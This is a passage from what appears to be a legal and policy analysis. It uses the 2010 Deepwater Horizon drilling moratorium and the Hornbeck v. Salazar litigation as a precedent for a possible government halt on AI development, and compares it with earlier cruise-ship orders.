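On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and started an 87-day oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In late May, the Interior Department, which regulates offshore drilling, ordered a six-month stop to new deepwater drilling. The order halted work on 33 exploratory wells run by many companies, while existing wells kept producing oil.

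Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied boats to the rigs, and other service companies brought the main lawsuit. As with the cruises, the order did not directly restrain the main plaintiffs. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman in New Orleans granted the companies a preliminary injunction. The department had an express power to suspend drilling that threatened serious harm, so he focused on its reasons. He concluded that it had not explained why one rig's failure made all the others dangerous.

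An appeals court refused to stay the injunction on 8 July. Four days later the department issued a new moratorium with a fuller explanation. The new order defined the rigs it covered by their equipment instead of the depth of the water. The department lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early. But companies had to meet new safety rules and show that they could contain a blowout, and the department did not approve a new well of the kind it had stopped until the end of February 2011. By then, some owners had moved their rigs abroad.

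On the facts, this is closer to an AI halt than the cruise orders are. The department stopped new development but let existing production continue, just as a halt to training would leave current models in use. It also stopped a whole sector because of one company's accident, arguing that other companies used similar equipment and methods. A government that stopped all AI developers after an incident at one would have to make the same argument, and would need better evidence than the department first gave Feldman.

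Unless Congress expressly authorizes the government to halt AI development, the cruise orders are a better legal precedent than the drilling case, because the CDC also relied on a general law. If Congress does authorize it, the drilling case becomes more useful, since the companies would then mainly dispute the evidence. Both cases show that a restart procedure can keep an industry idle long after the government has announced how it can resume operating.

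Neither industry faced the kind of competition that AI developers face. Oil left in the ground in 2010 was still there for the same companies to extract later, and cruise passengers could book again. If an AI developer stopped for six months, a rival might train a better model in that time and already be using it to build the next one.
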